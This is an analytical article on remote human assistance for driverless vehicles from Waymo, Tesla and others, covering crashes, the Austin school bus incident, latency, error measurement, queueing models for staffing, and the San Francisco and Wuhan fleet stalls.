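After a crash, an assistant's job is more like a dispatcher's. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report, describes how an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. She had got out of a car in a queue and crossed quickly in front of it. The Waymo car, travelling at 17 mph on the other side of the road, braked before hitting her and stopped in its lane. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, where it stayed until the police arrived. The girl reported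 minor injuries.

Nobody working remotely could have reacted in time to prevent that impact. But the car stayed where it had stopped until someone directed it to move, whereas the Cruise car in San Francisco had started to pull over within a tenth of a second. Waymo told Markey that it designs its cars to pull over after a collision, with or without an assistant's confirmation, and NTSB has not explained why this car waited.

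### Moving a stuck vehicle

Waymo has developed a tool for moving a car that has stopped on a high-speed road, in the lane next to the shoulder. A specially trained member of its Event Response Team, whose members all work in the United States, can prompt the car to move forward at 2 mph for a short distance, with the steering at a fixed angle, until it is out of the lane. At that speed, a car that points 20 degrees to the right of the road takes about 12 seconds to move 3.6 metres sideways. As of February 2026, Waymo had never used the tool outside training.

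This is the closest thing to remote driving that Waymo describes, because a person would decide when the car moves, but the company does not count it as remote driving.

Tesla lets its remote staff do more. They can nudge a car a short distance forward or backward, and they can take direct control if every other option fails. In its letter, Tesla says they can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and that the system then limits the car to 10 mph. But elsewhere in the letter, it says direct control begins only from a standstill. Tesla says it allows direct control so that remote staff can promptly move a car out of a bad position, without waiting for an employee or the emergency services to reach it.

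Several of these interventions have ended in crashes, which Tesla reported to NHTSA. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) describes three. In July 2025, a remote operator drove a car up a kerb in Austin and into a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026, another drove into a construction barricade at 9 mph. In May, a third was trying to get a car out of a dead-end street in Houston when the car went onto a grassy slope and hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph.

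Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that the first two cars had a safety monitor aboard but no passengers. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows*, reports that the total had risen to five by mid-October.

Lambert also points out that every remote takeover in the data ended in a collision, but the data consist of crash reports, which leave out takeovers without a crash. Five crashes could be a terrible record or a fairly good one, depending on whether Tesla's staff took control 50 times or 50,000, and Tesla has not published the number.

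The low speed limit reduces the damage but does not give the operator a better view. If information takes 0.2 seconds to travel each way and the operator needs a second to react, a car at 9 mph covers 5.6 metres before it starts to brake. At 2 mph it covers only 1.3 metres, but at that speed the operator in Houston still hit a stump that a person standing beside the car might have seen.

### What the latency figures measure

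Waymo publishes medians, so half of its messages take longer than 150 or 250 milliseconds, and the figures do not show how much longer. May Mobility's worst case is about four times its usual latency. Waymo's definition of latency covers only the time information takes to travel between the car and the assistant. It excludes the time it takes to assign the request and for the assistant to look at the scene and reply.

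Sending a question and receiving the answer takes about 0.3 seconds of transmission time with a US centre and 0.5 seconds with one in the Philippines. A car at 50 km/h travels 4.2 metres in 0.3 seconds and 6.9 metres in 0.5 seconds. Waymo says the whole exchange, including the person's work, takes "a matter of seconds" on average. If that means five seconds, using the overseas centre instead of a US one adds about 4%.

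Waymo and the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey disagree about how much distance affects latency. Waymo argues that the route through the network matters more, and notes that its two US centres are over 1,000 miles apart but have the same latency. Markey's office replies that the higher latency overseas undermines this argument. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so 1,000 miles adds only 8 milliseconds, while a 12,000-kilometre connection to the Philippines adds about 60. Distance could therefore account for more than half of the extra 100 milliseconds overseas and still make almost no difference within the United States.

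The senator's report also warns that a delay of only 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. It cites a 2019 study by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues, in which 28 people drove in a simulator with different delays and already performed worse at about 300 milliseconds. Someone who steers from a delayed picture is correcting an error that has since changed, so they tend to overcorrect and then have to steer back.

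An assistant who tells a stopped car whether a road is closed makes no such corrections, so the 300-millisecond figure cannot serve as a limit for remote assistance. Markey's staff acknowledge that no research or federal standard has established what latency is dangerous for remote assistance. The figure is more relevant to Tesla, the only one of the seven companies whose staff can take direct control, but Tesla did not disclose its latency.

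### The school bus in Austin

A remote assistant can give a wrong answer even over a fast connection, as the Austin school bus incident of 12 January 2026 shows. At about 7:55 a.m., a westbound bus had stopped in the right lane of East Oltorf Street, an undivided road with two through lanes in each direction, a turning lane and a 35 mph limit. Both of the bus's stop arms were on the side facing an oncoming Waymo car.

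According to the NTSB, the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then drove past the bus in the adjacent lane. The Waymo car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Before the assistant in Michigan answered "No", another vehicle overtook the car on its right and passed the bus. When the Waymo car drove on, the vehicle behind followed it past the bus.

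The NTSB has not yet explained the wrong answer or said what the assistant could see, how long they took to reply or what training they had. The three vehicles in the lane beside the bus passed between it and the Waymo car. One of them could have briefly blocked the camera's view of the stop arms, but this is speculation.

The wording of the question may also have contributed. It combines two facts, so "No" could mean either that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off, and the car could not determine which the assistant meant. If the car had asked two separate questions, an answer that the vehicle was not a school bus might have conflicted with the car's own confident classification and given it a reason to ask again.

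In the report, the senator asks whether the assistant had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had given them outdated information. The senator also criticises Waymo for using staff in the Philippines who hold Philippine licences. This assistant was in Michigan, so the case doesn't show whether overseas staff are as reliable as US staff. A slow connection is an unlikely cause, because a delay of a fraction of a second would matter only if the signals had changed at that moment.

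Austin's school district had recorded at least two dozen similar violations by Waymo cars when NTSB opened its investigation in January, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. The district had asked Waymo to stop operating while its school buses were running, but the company refused. Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reported that NTSB later added an incident from 25 March. It is unclear how many of these incidents involved a remote assistant.

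Waymo updated its software in November 2025 and issued a recall in December that covered 3,067 vehicles. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether that remedy was adequate, because most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the remedy was fully installed. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. A software update can change the question sent to a remote assistant and how the car handles the reply, but it cannot stop the assistant from giving a wrong answer.

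The NTSB's findings are still preliminary. CBS News reported that the investigation could take 12 to 14 months, which would mean a final report in early 2027. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, says it could take up to 24 months. He notes that the NTSB is not a regulator and that companies do not have to follow its recommendations, but argues that the recommendations are valuable because the whole industry can learn from them.

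### Can a vehicle reject a wrong answer?

All seven companies assured Markey that their vehicles would not follow unsafe advice. Motional, for example, said its cars will not follow a suggested path if they detect an object in it. Waymo cited a car that delayed a suggested manoeuvre because it had detected a cyclist about to enter the path, and said it tests this ability in every software release. Markey's staff see the Austin case as a reason to doubt these assurances.

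The assurances are more convincing when an assistant draws a path than when the assistant states a fact. The car can add its own width and a safety margin to the path, then check whether any object is in that area or likely to enter it. It can repeat this check many times a second as it moves, using information it already has, so an outdated or careless path doesn't have to cause a crash. The check fails if the car has failed to detect an object, or if the path is clear but illegal.

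A factual answer is harder for the car to check, because the car asked only because it was unsure of that fact. In Austin, the road past the bus may well have been clear, in which case a check for obstacles would have found no reason to stop. But whether the car was allowed to go depended on the signals, and the assistant had just told it that they were not active.

The car can still compare the answer with its own evidence, provided that its software does not replace that evidence with the answer. Suppose the car estimates a 70% chance that the signals are active, and assistants get such questions wrong 2% of the time, whichever answer is correct. The odds that the signals are active start at 0.70/0.30, or 2.33. An answer of "No" multiplies them by 0.02/0.98, which gives odds of 0.048, or a probability of 4.5%.

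That probability is still too high for the car to drive on. If passing an active school bus counts as a loss of 1,000 and waiting a little longer as a loss of 1, driving on has an expected loss of 45. The car should therefore wait, look again or ask someone else. If it had initially estimated a 99% chance that the signals were active, the probability after a "No" would still be 67%, and it should reject the answer.

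Waymo says its cars sometimes request advice as an additional safeguard when they could confidently proceed without it, so even a car with a 99% estimate might ask. The company has not disclosed what probability the Austin car gave to active signals or how its software combined that estimate with the assistant's reply. Those two facts would show whether the car could have rejected the answer.

The calculation also assumes that the car and the assistant make independent errors, which is wrong if a passing van hides the stop arms from both.

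The check should be stricter when the assistant answers "No", because that answer sets the car in motion. A "Yes" keeps the car stopped, which is usually safe for the minute or so that children need to board. In one simple version, the car would stay stopped for as long as it detects flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, whatever the assistant says. It might then get stuck behind a broken-down bus with its lights on, so a more senior person would need a way to release it.

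### How often are assistants wrong?

None of the seven companies gave Markey an error rate. Motional said that its assistants had not caused or contributed to a crash or near-miss. But an assistant can give a wrong answer without causing a crash, as happened in Austin, so a crash record does not show how often answers are wrong.

Companies already collect much of the data they would need to measure how often remote assistants give wrong answers. Waymo logs every interaction and reviews a sample for quality. Tesla audits selected sessions every week, and May Mobility searches its database for sessions that staff could have handled better. To estimate an error rate from these reviews, reviewers would have to choose sessions at random and decide on the correct answer without seeing the assistant's. If they found no errors in 1,500 sessions, they could conclude with 95% confidence that the error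 rate was below 0.2%.

A random sample would contain few school buses, so the company would also need to test rare situations. It could put recorded scenes with known answers into the assistants' normal queue without telling them which requests came from a real car. Airport security staff are tested in a similar way, with software that adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags.

Experiments on other visual tasks suggest that assistants may be worst at noticing what they rarely see. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search cluttered images for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. If most of the buses that cars ask about have their signals off, assistants may likewise get used to answering "No". Waymo has not published how often the right answer to such questions is "Yes", so it is unclear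 whether this effect applies to its assistants.

Assistants also start each session with little situation awareness, which is knowing what is around the vehicle, understanding its significance and anticipating what will happen next. A driver builds it up over several minutes, but a Waymo assistant handles a request from a shared pool in seconds and then takes another, which may come from a different city. The assistant may not know that the car has just passed a school, or that a van now blocking the view was moving a moment ago.

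Researchers can measure situation awareness by stopping a simulation without warning, blanking the screen and asking participants where the other vehicles were and what they were about to do. For remote assistance, they could compare people who see only live video with people who also see the previous ten seconds. Researchers should record both accuracy and response time, because people can usually answer faster if they accept more errors.

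In an experiment by Veitch and colleagues, people supervising vessels did worse when they had less time or more vessels. These results apply only partly to cars, because the participants had to take control of a vessel, whereas a car's remote assistant usually answers one narrow question while the car stands still. The finding about time pressure probably applies better than the finding about the number of vessels, since Waymo's assistants do not watch a group of cars.

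Companies can put remote assistants under time pressure by judging them partly on speed. Waymo measures its assistants by correctness and handling time, and Motional by successful sessions and the time to connect and resolve a request. Speed matters when a car is blocking traffic, but an assistant with a target of a few seconds has a reason to answer while a passing van is still blocking the view.

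Working hours also differ widely. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour day or night shifts, three or four days a week. May Mobility's shifts last 7 hours and 45 minutes, with a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes of work and half an hour for lunch. Tesla's staff typically do 7.5 hours of active work, and Waymo gives examples of nine-hour shifts, including one from 9 p.m. to 6 a.m. None of the companies reported whether errors become more common towards the end of a shift, though they could check this in their logs.

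### Reducing errors

The most direct remedy is to ask a second person. If two assistants are each wrong 2% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong in only 0.04% of cases, a fiftyfold reduction. The benefit is much smaller if they make the same mistakes. Suppose that 1% of questions come with images that mislead everyone, and that each assistant independently gets 1% of the remaining questions wrong. Each is still wrong about 2% of the time, but both are wrong in just over 1% of cases, so the second answer cuts the error rate by only about half.

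A second assistant should therefore have different information, such as another camera or a later image, and should not see the first answer. To save staff time, the car could ask for a second answer only when the first would let it do something risky. Under that rule, the car in Austin would have accepted a "Yes" without confirmation but sent a "No" to someone else before moving.

A sharper picture can prevent errors that a second person would repeat. The octagonal sign on a school bus's stop arm is about 45 centimetres across. At 30 metres, it spans 27 pixels in an image that is 1,920 pixels wide and shows a 60-degree view. If the car reduces the image to a width of 640 pixels to save bandwidth, the sign spans 9 pixels, which may be too small for a person to recognise. A stopped car has time to send a still picture at full resolution, along with a few seconds of recorded video to show whether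 the lights are flashing.

Zoox also gives its staff the car's audio, which could help them notice a siren before the emergency vehicle comes into view. Their screen shows the car's planned action as well. This may prompt assistants to think about the consequences of an answer, because "the car will drive past the bus" is harder to approve by mistake than a bare "No".

Motional trains its remote assistants for about 60 days, through classroom teaching, practice on a closed course and supervised work. Waymo uses simulations based on recorded events, tests assistants on each type of request and requires them to recertify every six months. Its overseas staff do not need a US licence, but they learn local US road rules. They particularly need training on school buses, because many countries do not require traffic in both directions to stop for them.

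The companies also respond to mistakes differently. Waymo immediately withdraws an assistant's certification after a mistake and requires more training before they return to live work. May Mobility turns the event into a training simulation and counsels the person individually, and it can dismiss them if the problem persists or is severe enough. Aurora investigates the cause of the error, which can lead it to change the software or the procedure, and it prohibits retaliation against staff who report safety concerns.

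Aurora's approach seems more likely to uncover a badly worded question or a poor camera view, because it does not assume that the assistant was at fault. Removing assistants from live work can still be sensible if they don't know a rule. But if they expect to lose their certification after every error, they may be reluctant to report mistakes that nobody else has noticed.

Outside audits can check whether a company follows its own procedures. In 2025, the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's remote assistance programme. According to Waymo's letter, the auditors examined training, working practices and cybersecurity, and spent several days at one of Waymo's centres. They also assessed whether the work counted as remote assistance rather than remote driving, and confirmed that Waymo's policies and practices followed the AVSC's best practice.

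Waymo's description of the audit does not mention measuring how often assistants' answers were correct or testing whether a car rejects a false factual answer. The audit also took place before the Austin incident. Future auditors could check accuracy by having independent reviewers answer a random sample of past requests. They could also feed wrong answers to the driving software in a simulator to see which ones it accepts.

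## How many assistants does a fleet need?

The number of assistants a fleet needs depends on how often vehicles ask for help, how long each answer takes and how long a vehicle can safely wait. Companies publish little about any of these. Senator Markey asked all seven companies how often their vehicles use remote assistance, and none gave a figure. Aurora said only that the frequency varies, and Tesla did not address the question. May Mobility argued that its numbers would be misleading because companies measure sessions differently.

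Waymo's letter said that software improvements have "materially reduced" the number of requests per mile, but it did not give the rate, which could be one request every five miles or one every 500. Waymo also said that its cars resolve the "vast majority" of requests before an assistant does. This does not show how much work the assistants do, because an assistant may already have spent time looking at the video.

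Cruise was more specific in November 2023, the month after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, wrote on the forum Hacker News that remote staff were assisting its cars 2% to 4% of the time. A spokesperson told CNBC that a car started a session every four to five miles, and that Cruise had roughly one assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. That staffing ratio is consistent with Vogt's figure, since 20 cars that each need help 3% of the time would keep one assistant busy for 60% of a shift.

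They are now history, because Cruise no longer runs taxis and other companies' software may need much less help.

### What 43 vehicles per assistant means

In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any given time for just over 3,000 vehicles, or roughly 43 vehicles per assistant. The fleet has grown since then. The Ukrainian site GSMinfo, summarising an investigation by the magazine Fast Company, reports more than 4,000 cars in 15 US cities, and Waymo's November recall covered 4,488. With 70 assistants, a fleet of 4,488 would mean about 64 vehicles each, but Waymo may have hired more people since February.

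The ratio doesn't measure how well the cars drive by themselves. Waymo's cars were driving more than 4 million miles a week in February, which is about 24,000 miles in an average hour, or 340 miles for each assistant on duty. If an answer takes 30 seconds, the 70 assistants on duty can give at most 8,400 answers an hour, or one for every 2.8 miles. The same staff could therefore be constantly busy with a request every three miles or mostly idle with one every 300.

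The ratio also compares unlike groups. The 3,000 vehicles include cars that are charging or parked. The 70 assistants include senior staff who deal with crashes and the police, but not the people who drive to a stranded car and move it.

### A queue of requests

Telephone engineers solved a similar problem more than a century ago, when they worked out how many operators an exchange needed. Suppose, for illustration, that each of 3,000 vehicles makes two requests an hour and that each request takes an assistant 30 seconds. Neither the request rate nor the handling time is an estimate for Waymo. The fleet then makes 6,000 requests an hour, which take 50 hours of work to answer, enough to keep 50 assistants continuously busy.

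Fifty assistants would not be enough, because requests arrive at random and sometimes bunch together. The Erlang C formula gives the probability that a request has to wait:

*P* = *X*/(*X* + *Y*)

*X* = (*a*ᶜ/*c*!) × *c*/(*c* − *a*)

*Y* = 1 + *a* + *a*²/2! + … + *a*ᶜ⁻¹/(*c* − 1)!

Here *a* is the load and *c* is the number of assistants on duty, which must be larger than *a*. Requests that have to wait do so for an average of *s*/(*c* − *a*), where *s* is the average time an answer takes. The table applies the formula to 3,000 vehicles and 70 assistants.

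| Requests per vehicle per hour (assumed) | Load | Share of requests that wait | Average delay of those that wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 0.5% | 1.5 seconds |
| 2.4 | 60 | 15% | 3 seconds |
| 2.7 | 67.5 | 68% | 12 seconds |
| 3 | 75 | All, after a short time | Grows without limit |

At three requests per vehicle per hour, the fleet makes 9,000 requests an hour and the assistants can answer only 8,400. The backlog grows by 600 an hour, so after one hour a new request waits more than four minutes. The 11% rise from 2.7 to 3 requests turns a delay of seconds into one that keeps growing, and a manager who watches only the average delay would get little warning.

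Slower answers have the same effect as more requests. If cars still make two requests an hour but each takes 45 seconds instead of 30, the load is again 75. Assistants need longer to answer in an emergency, when the pictures are harder to understand.

Large fleets need fewer assistants per vehicle. A fleet of 300 cars with two 30-second requests per car per hour keeps 5 assistants busy on average, but it needs 12 so that only about 0.6% of requests wait. That is 25 cars per assistant, compared with 43 in the larger fleet, even though the cars are equally good. Random peaks in demand are smaller relative to the average in a large fleet, so it needs proportionally fewer spare assistants.

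The formula assumes that requests are independent, that answer times follow an exponential distribution and that no car withdraws its request. Waymo's cars often resolve a question while they wait, but this shortens the queue, so assuming no withdrawals is less dangerous than assuming independence.

### Requests that arrive in batches

*Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2019) studies what happens when requests arrive in batches, as they would in a technique called look-ahead assistance. When a car approaches something doubtful, software simulates many ways the next few seconds might go and sends each one to a different person, so that the car has an instruction ready for whichever one happens.

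Their model treats the jobs in progress like water in a reservoir. Each batch adds a large amount at once. The level then falls at a constant rate while everyone is busy, and more and more slowly once there are enough people to work on every job. This approximation becomes accurate when batches are large, and it is much easier to calculate than following every job separately. Assuming a job takes one minute on average, the researchers then looked for the smallest staff that would keep the chance of finding everyone busy to 0.1%.

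They found that the required staff grows more slowly than the number of batches but in direct proportion to their size. The Los Angeles area has 2.1 times as many vehicle miles as the Minneapolis area, but in the model it needs only 1.8 times as many people. A company that treated batches as a higher rate of single requests would always hire too few people.

The staffing levels are poor forecasts. Daw and colleagues used California's 2018 figures for disengagements, in which a test car's automated driving ended. Cruise's cars disengaged once every 5,205 miles and Waymo's once every 11,154 miles. In 2023, Cruise's cars started remote sessions about a thousand times as often as they had disengaged in 2018. The published staffing levels also look too low for the 0.1% target. For New York, the paper gives a staff of 27.1 times the batch size, but its rougher bell-curve approximation gives about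 34 times.

The effect of batches applies to more than look-ahead assistance, because cars that meet the same problem at the same moment also create a batch. If requests arrive in groups of *n*, the standard deviation of the number in progress is about

√(*a*(*n* + 1)/2)

With a load of 50 and requests arriving one at a time, the standard deviation is 7.1, so 70 assistants are 2.8 standard deviations above the average. If the cars make the same number of requests but in groups of 20, the standard deviation rises to 22.9, and the same margin requires about 115 assistants.

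### The San Francisco blackout

During the San Francisco power failure of 20 December 2025, many Waymo cars requested confirmation at dark traffic signals at the same time, which caused a backlog. *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026), a San Francisco Chronicle account reprinted by Mass Transit, reports that Waymo told the newspaper at 4 p.m. that it was still serving the city. At 5:46 p.m. the mayor texted Waymo's co-chief executive that one of its cars was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. Waymo paused the service at 6 p.m.

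Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported in January that Waymo would not disclose how many cars had stalled. The figures emerged at a city hearing. Waymo's data, filed with the state's utilities commission, listed 1,593 stoppages, according to The Voice of San Francisco. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* reported that each lasted at least two minutes, so they totaled at least 53 hours.

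The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this figure probably counts stoppages rather than cars. Jacobs's *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark* puts Waymo's Bay Area fleet at a little over 800 cars, so many must have stopped more than once. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. SFCTA reports that at least three cars directly hindered the emergency services, and one delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes.

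The number of dark signals does not by itself explain the backlog. Waymo's cars crossed just over 7,000 that day. If they had asked for help at every one and each answer had taken 30 seconds, the answers would have taken about 58 hours of work, enough to keep about 15 assistants busy for four hours. Waymo has not said how many people were on duty, but if there were about 70, as in February, they could have handled much of this extra work.

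A short, sharp peak in requests could explain more. Suppose that normal requests keep 50 of 70 assistants busy on average, and that 500 extra requests arrive within five minutes. The assistants can answer 140 requests a minute, but 200 a minute arrive, so the queue reaches 300. The last car in it waits just over two minutes. Even if no more extra requests come, the queue takes another seven and a half minutes to clear.

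The waiting also creates new requests. A car that stands in a junction blocks others, including other Waymo cars, and some of those then ask for help too. If each request leads to *r* more on average, the total is

1 + *r* + *r*² + … = 1/(1 − *r*)

times the original number. With *r* = 0.5 the load doubles, and when *r* reaches 1 it grows without limit until something else changes. In ordinary traffic, a delay can have the opposite effect, because the obstacle may leave and the car no longer needs an answer. A dark signal stays dark.

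In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, suggests a related cause. He has noticed that companies often have inadequate systems for sorting and assigning requests when there are too many to answer. He suspects that such a system can create spiralling delays, longer than the shortage of people alone would cause. He also raises the possibility that the cars rejected the assistants' suggestions. He labels these explanations speculation.

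The cars' connection to the assistants may have failed too. Tech Brew's *The day the robotaxis froze* (2026) reports that the cellular network was down during the blackout, but Waymo's account mentions only a spike in requests. If some cars could not reach an assistant, more assistants would not have helped them. Nobody outside Waymo can separate the effects of staffing, software and the network without knowing when each request was made and answered.

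Waymo updated its software to give cars information about regional outages, so that they can cross junctions where the traffic lights are out with less delay. Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation checks "out of an abundance of caution" during its early deployment, and that they had worked in smaller power failures. It also promised to revise its emergency procedures, but did not announce any additional assistants.

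This reduces the number of requests, which is the right place to start if the cars judge dark signals well. The 7,000 crossings suggest that they often do. An assistant's check is worth keeping if it changes one decision in 20, but it is a poor use of an assistant in a blackout if it changes only one in 10,000. Waymo has not published how often an assistant told a car to wait, which would show what the fleet loses by asking less.

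### The stall in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, many driverless taxis from Apollo Go, the taxi service of the technology company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan, China. Police received the first reports at 8:57 p.m., and the authorities and the company sent people to the scene, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The Express Tribune (2026) reported a traffic officer's estimate that at least 100 cars had stopped. Apollo Go had over 1,000 cars in the city, so roughly a tenth of them may have stopped. Some passengers could open the doors but were afraid to step out into heavy traffic.

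The Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan looks like the San Francisco blackout, but no early report shows that an overload of assistants caused it. The police blamed a "system failure" and said the investigation was continuing. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought the failure was probably in the link between the cars and the company's central system, not in the driving software, according to Jiemian's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*.

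If Zhu is right, remote assistance was involved only because it was unavailable. A company with one assistant for every car could still have been unable to move the cars. The queueing model assumes that requests reach the queue, so it cannot give a staffing level that protects against a broken communication link.

Flat batteries caused a later stall. On 4 July 2026, Waymo cars stuck in holiday gridlock in San Francisco ran out of power and blocked traffic for hours, according to *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026). An assistant cannot move a car with a flat battery, so the number of crews who can reach the cars limits how quickly the road clears. If ten crews each need half an hour per car, they take more than three hours to clear 63 cars, and the gridlock that stranded the cars also slows the crews.

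### Spare staff and priorities

The simplest way to shorten a long queue is to add assistants. In the example with three requests per vehicle per hour, 76 assistants would stop the backlog from growing, and 99 would bring the share of requests that wait back to 0.5%. A company would have to pay the 29 extra assistants all year to cover peaks that might last a few hours.

Sharing staff between cities costs less, because a blackout in San Francisco does not create requests in Phoenix. If one of Waymo's four centres fails, the others take over its work, and the company's letter says it can deploy more assistants when necessary. Zoox monitors how busy its staff are and can move sessions to another centre or call in more people. But if those people need half an hour to start work and the backlog grows by 600 requests an hour, 300 requests will have built up by the time they start.

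Assistants must also be qualified for the requests they receive. Waymo certifies them separately for each type of request, so the number who can answer a particular request may be well below 70. A blackout concentrates demand on a few types.

Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Such a rule would have to specify the kind of emergency, because a staff large enough for a local power failure might be far too small for an earthquake that also damages roads and phone masts.

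A priority queue can shorten the wait for the most urgent requests, though it does not reduce the total work. Suppose each vehicle makes 2.7 requests an hour and the average wait is about 8 seconds. If the most urgent tenth of requests get priority, their average wait falls to 0.3 seconds, while the average for the other requests rises to 9 seconds. At three requests an hour, the backlog grows without limit, but it consists entirely of the other requests, so the urgent tenth would still wait only about half a second.

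Deciding which requests are urgent is difficult. A car that blocks a fire engine should come first, but the car may not recognise the fire engine. If one car in a jam blocks five others, an assistant should free that car first, even if it requested help last and has no passenger. Smith doubts that this is possible when a company's software treats each car as independent. The software would need to track which cars are blocking which.

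### Fewer requests

One answer can sometimes serve the whole fleet. Suppose 3,000 of the 9,000 requests an hour concern the same 100 junctions. If assistants confirm once for each junction that its signals are off, and the system passes this on to every car, 100 answers replace 3,000. The load falls from 75 to 51, which 70 assistants can handle easily.

Cars can share answers about facts that stay true for some time and are the same for every car, such as a signal without power or a closed road, but not answers to questions like "is it safe to cross now?", which change within seconds. Each shared answer needs a location and an expiry time, and a car should ignore a report that a signal has no power if the signal in front of it is lit.

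A mistake in a shared answer also affects more cars. The wrong "No" about the school bus in Austin affected one car, but if it had been shared across the fleet, it could have sent every car in the area past the bus. Because there are few shared questions, a company can have two or three people check each one independently.

Another option is to make cars ask less readily as the queue grows. This follows from the rule for asking, since a longer delay raises the chance of error needed to justify a request. If the higher threshold also removes 3,000 requests an hour, the load falls to 50, but the cars must make those decisions alone. If they are wrong 1% of the time and assistants are wrong 0.2% of the time, 3,000 decisions produce 30 errors an hour instead of 6. Most may be harmless, but the company is accepting the extra errors to save time.

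Moving thresholds can also make the queue unstable. If every car is told at the same moment that the queue is long, they may all stop asking for help, then all start again when it empties. The system can reduce this by changing the threshold gradually and at slightly different times for different cars. It also needs an upper limit on the chance of a serious error, above which a car should wait or pull over, however long the queue is.

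Taking cars out of service reduces every kind of demand on assistants, including questions that nobody foresaw. At three requests an hour each, 2,000 cars create a load of 50, so a company with 70 assistants would have to withdraw 1,000 of its 3,000 cars. Zoox told Markey that it makes fewer taxis available when its assistants become too busy. Withdrawing cars loses fares and strands customers during an emergency that may also have stopped the trains.

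Refusing new trips works only if the company acts early, because cars that already have passengers stay on the road, and a car driving back to its depot may cross more dark junctions and ask for help at each. In San Francisco, Waymo paused its service at 6 p.m., but some cars were still heading back to base at 8:24 p.m., according to the texts that Mass Transit describes. A company could automatically stop accepting trips once requests have exceeded the assistants' capacity for a few minutes.

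In a blackout, a company could sensibly start by sharing the answers that every car needs, then give priority to cars that block others, and stop new trips while both measures take effect. Raising the threshold for asking should come later because it reduces safety somewhat. Calling in more staff is too slow to prevent the first jam. If the communication link fails, the company can't send any of these instructions, and each car must rely on its onboard software to find a safe place to stop.

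## How far should a design depend on remote people?

Most companies say their vehicles must be safe even if nobody answers a request for help. Aurora has made this a safety requirement. According to Interiano, if an assistant fails to respond for any reason, the truck should make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Zoox says its taxis can drive and pull over without any connection to its staff, so avoiding a collision never depends on an assistant answering in time. A Waymo car that loses contact can keep driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over.

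Motional says its cars can operate safely without a connection, but it still brings a car to a safe state if the connection drops, partly to keep track of its fleet. It says remote help is neither a substitute for capable software nor a failsafe.

These assurances mainly concern crashes. A car that stops in a junction because nobody answered its request for help may block an ambulance even if it hits no one. The Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026) reports that NHTSA told developers in a letter of 8 July 2026 that it had found a clear pattern of driverless vehicles interfering with the police and other emergency services. A fleet may therefore need remote people to get its cars out of the way, even if it can avoid collisions without them.

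Tesla allows remote driving as a last resort so that a stuck car does not have to wait for a crew. Before the car accepts a command, its software checks the connection quality and the vehicle's condition. Remote driving can help a car stuck in a dead-end street, but a car that has lost its connection still has to wait for someone to reach it.

### Is the assistant part of the driver?

In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman argues that remote assistants do part of the driving even if they never steer. An assistant who tells a car the colour of a traffic light does something a driver would otherwise do. Waymo told a Senate committee in February 2026 that such information is "just one additional input". Koopman replies that an accelerator pedal is also just one input to a car's computer.

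Koopman suggests that a Waymo car may drop to SAE Level 2 for a few tens of seconds while it gets help. The label fits badly, because a person who supervises a Level 2 system has to watch the road throughout, whereas Waymo's assistant answers one question and the car still has to avoid collisions. But Koopman's main conclusion is that it matters whether the taxi and the assistant together are acceptably safe, and this doesn't depend on the label.

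Waymo's crash record already partly measures that combination. In its letter to Markey, Waymo says that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the same areas. Those miles presumably include every trip on which an assistant helped. Waymo's own figure doesn't show what the assistants contributed or what would happen if each had to serve twice as many cars.

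Bryant Walker Smith told the same committee that the companies are the drivers, according to CBS News' *Tesla and Waymo executives defend the safety of self-driving cars*. On this view, a company is responsible for a mistake whether its software or its remote assistant made it. That would make blame simpler to assign, but lawmakers would still have to decide which remote staff need a driving licence.

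Senator Markey wants federal standards for remote assistance and more disclosure (Senator Markey's office, 2026). In its letter, Waymo declines to say how often its vehicles request help. It argues that the raw number of requests is not material to how well its system drives, and that publishing it would show competitors its engineering progress and growth plans.

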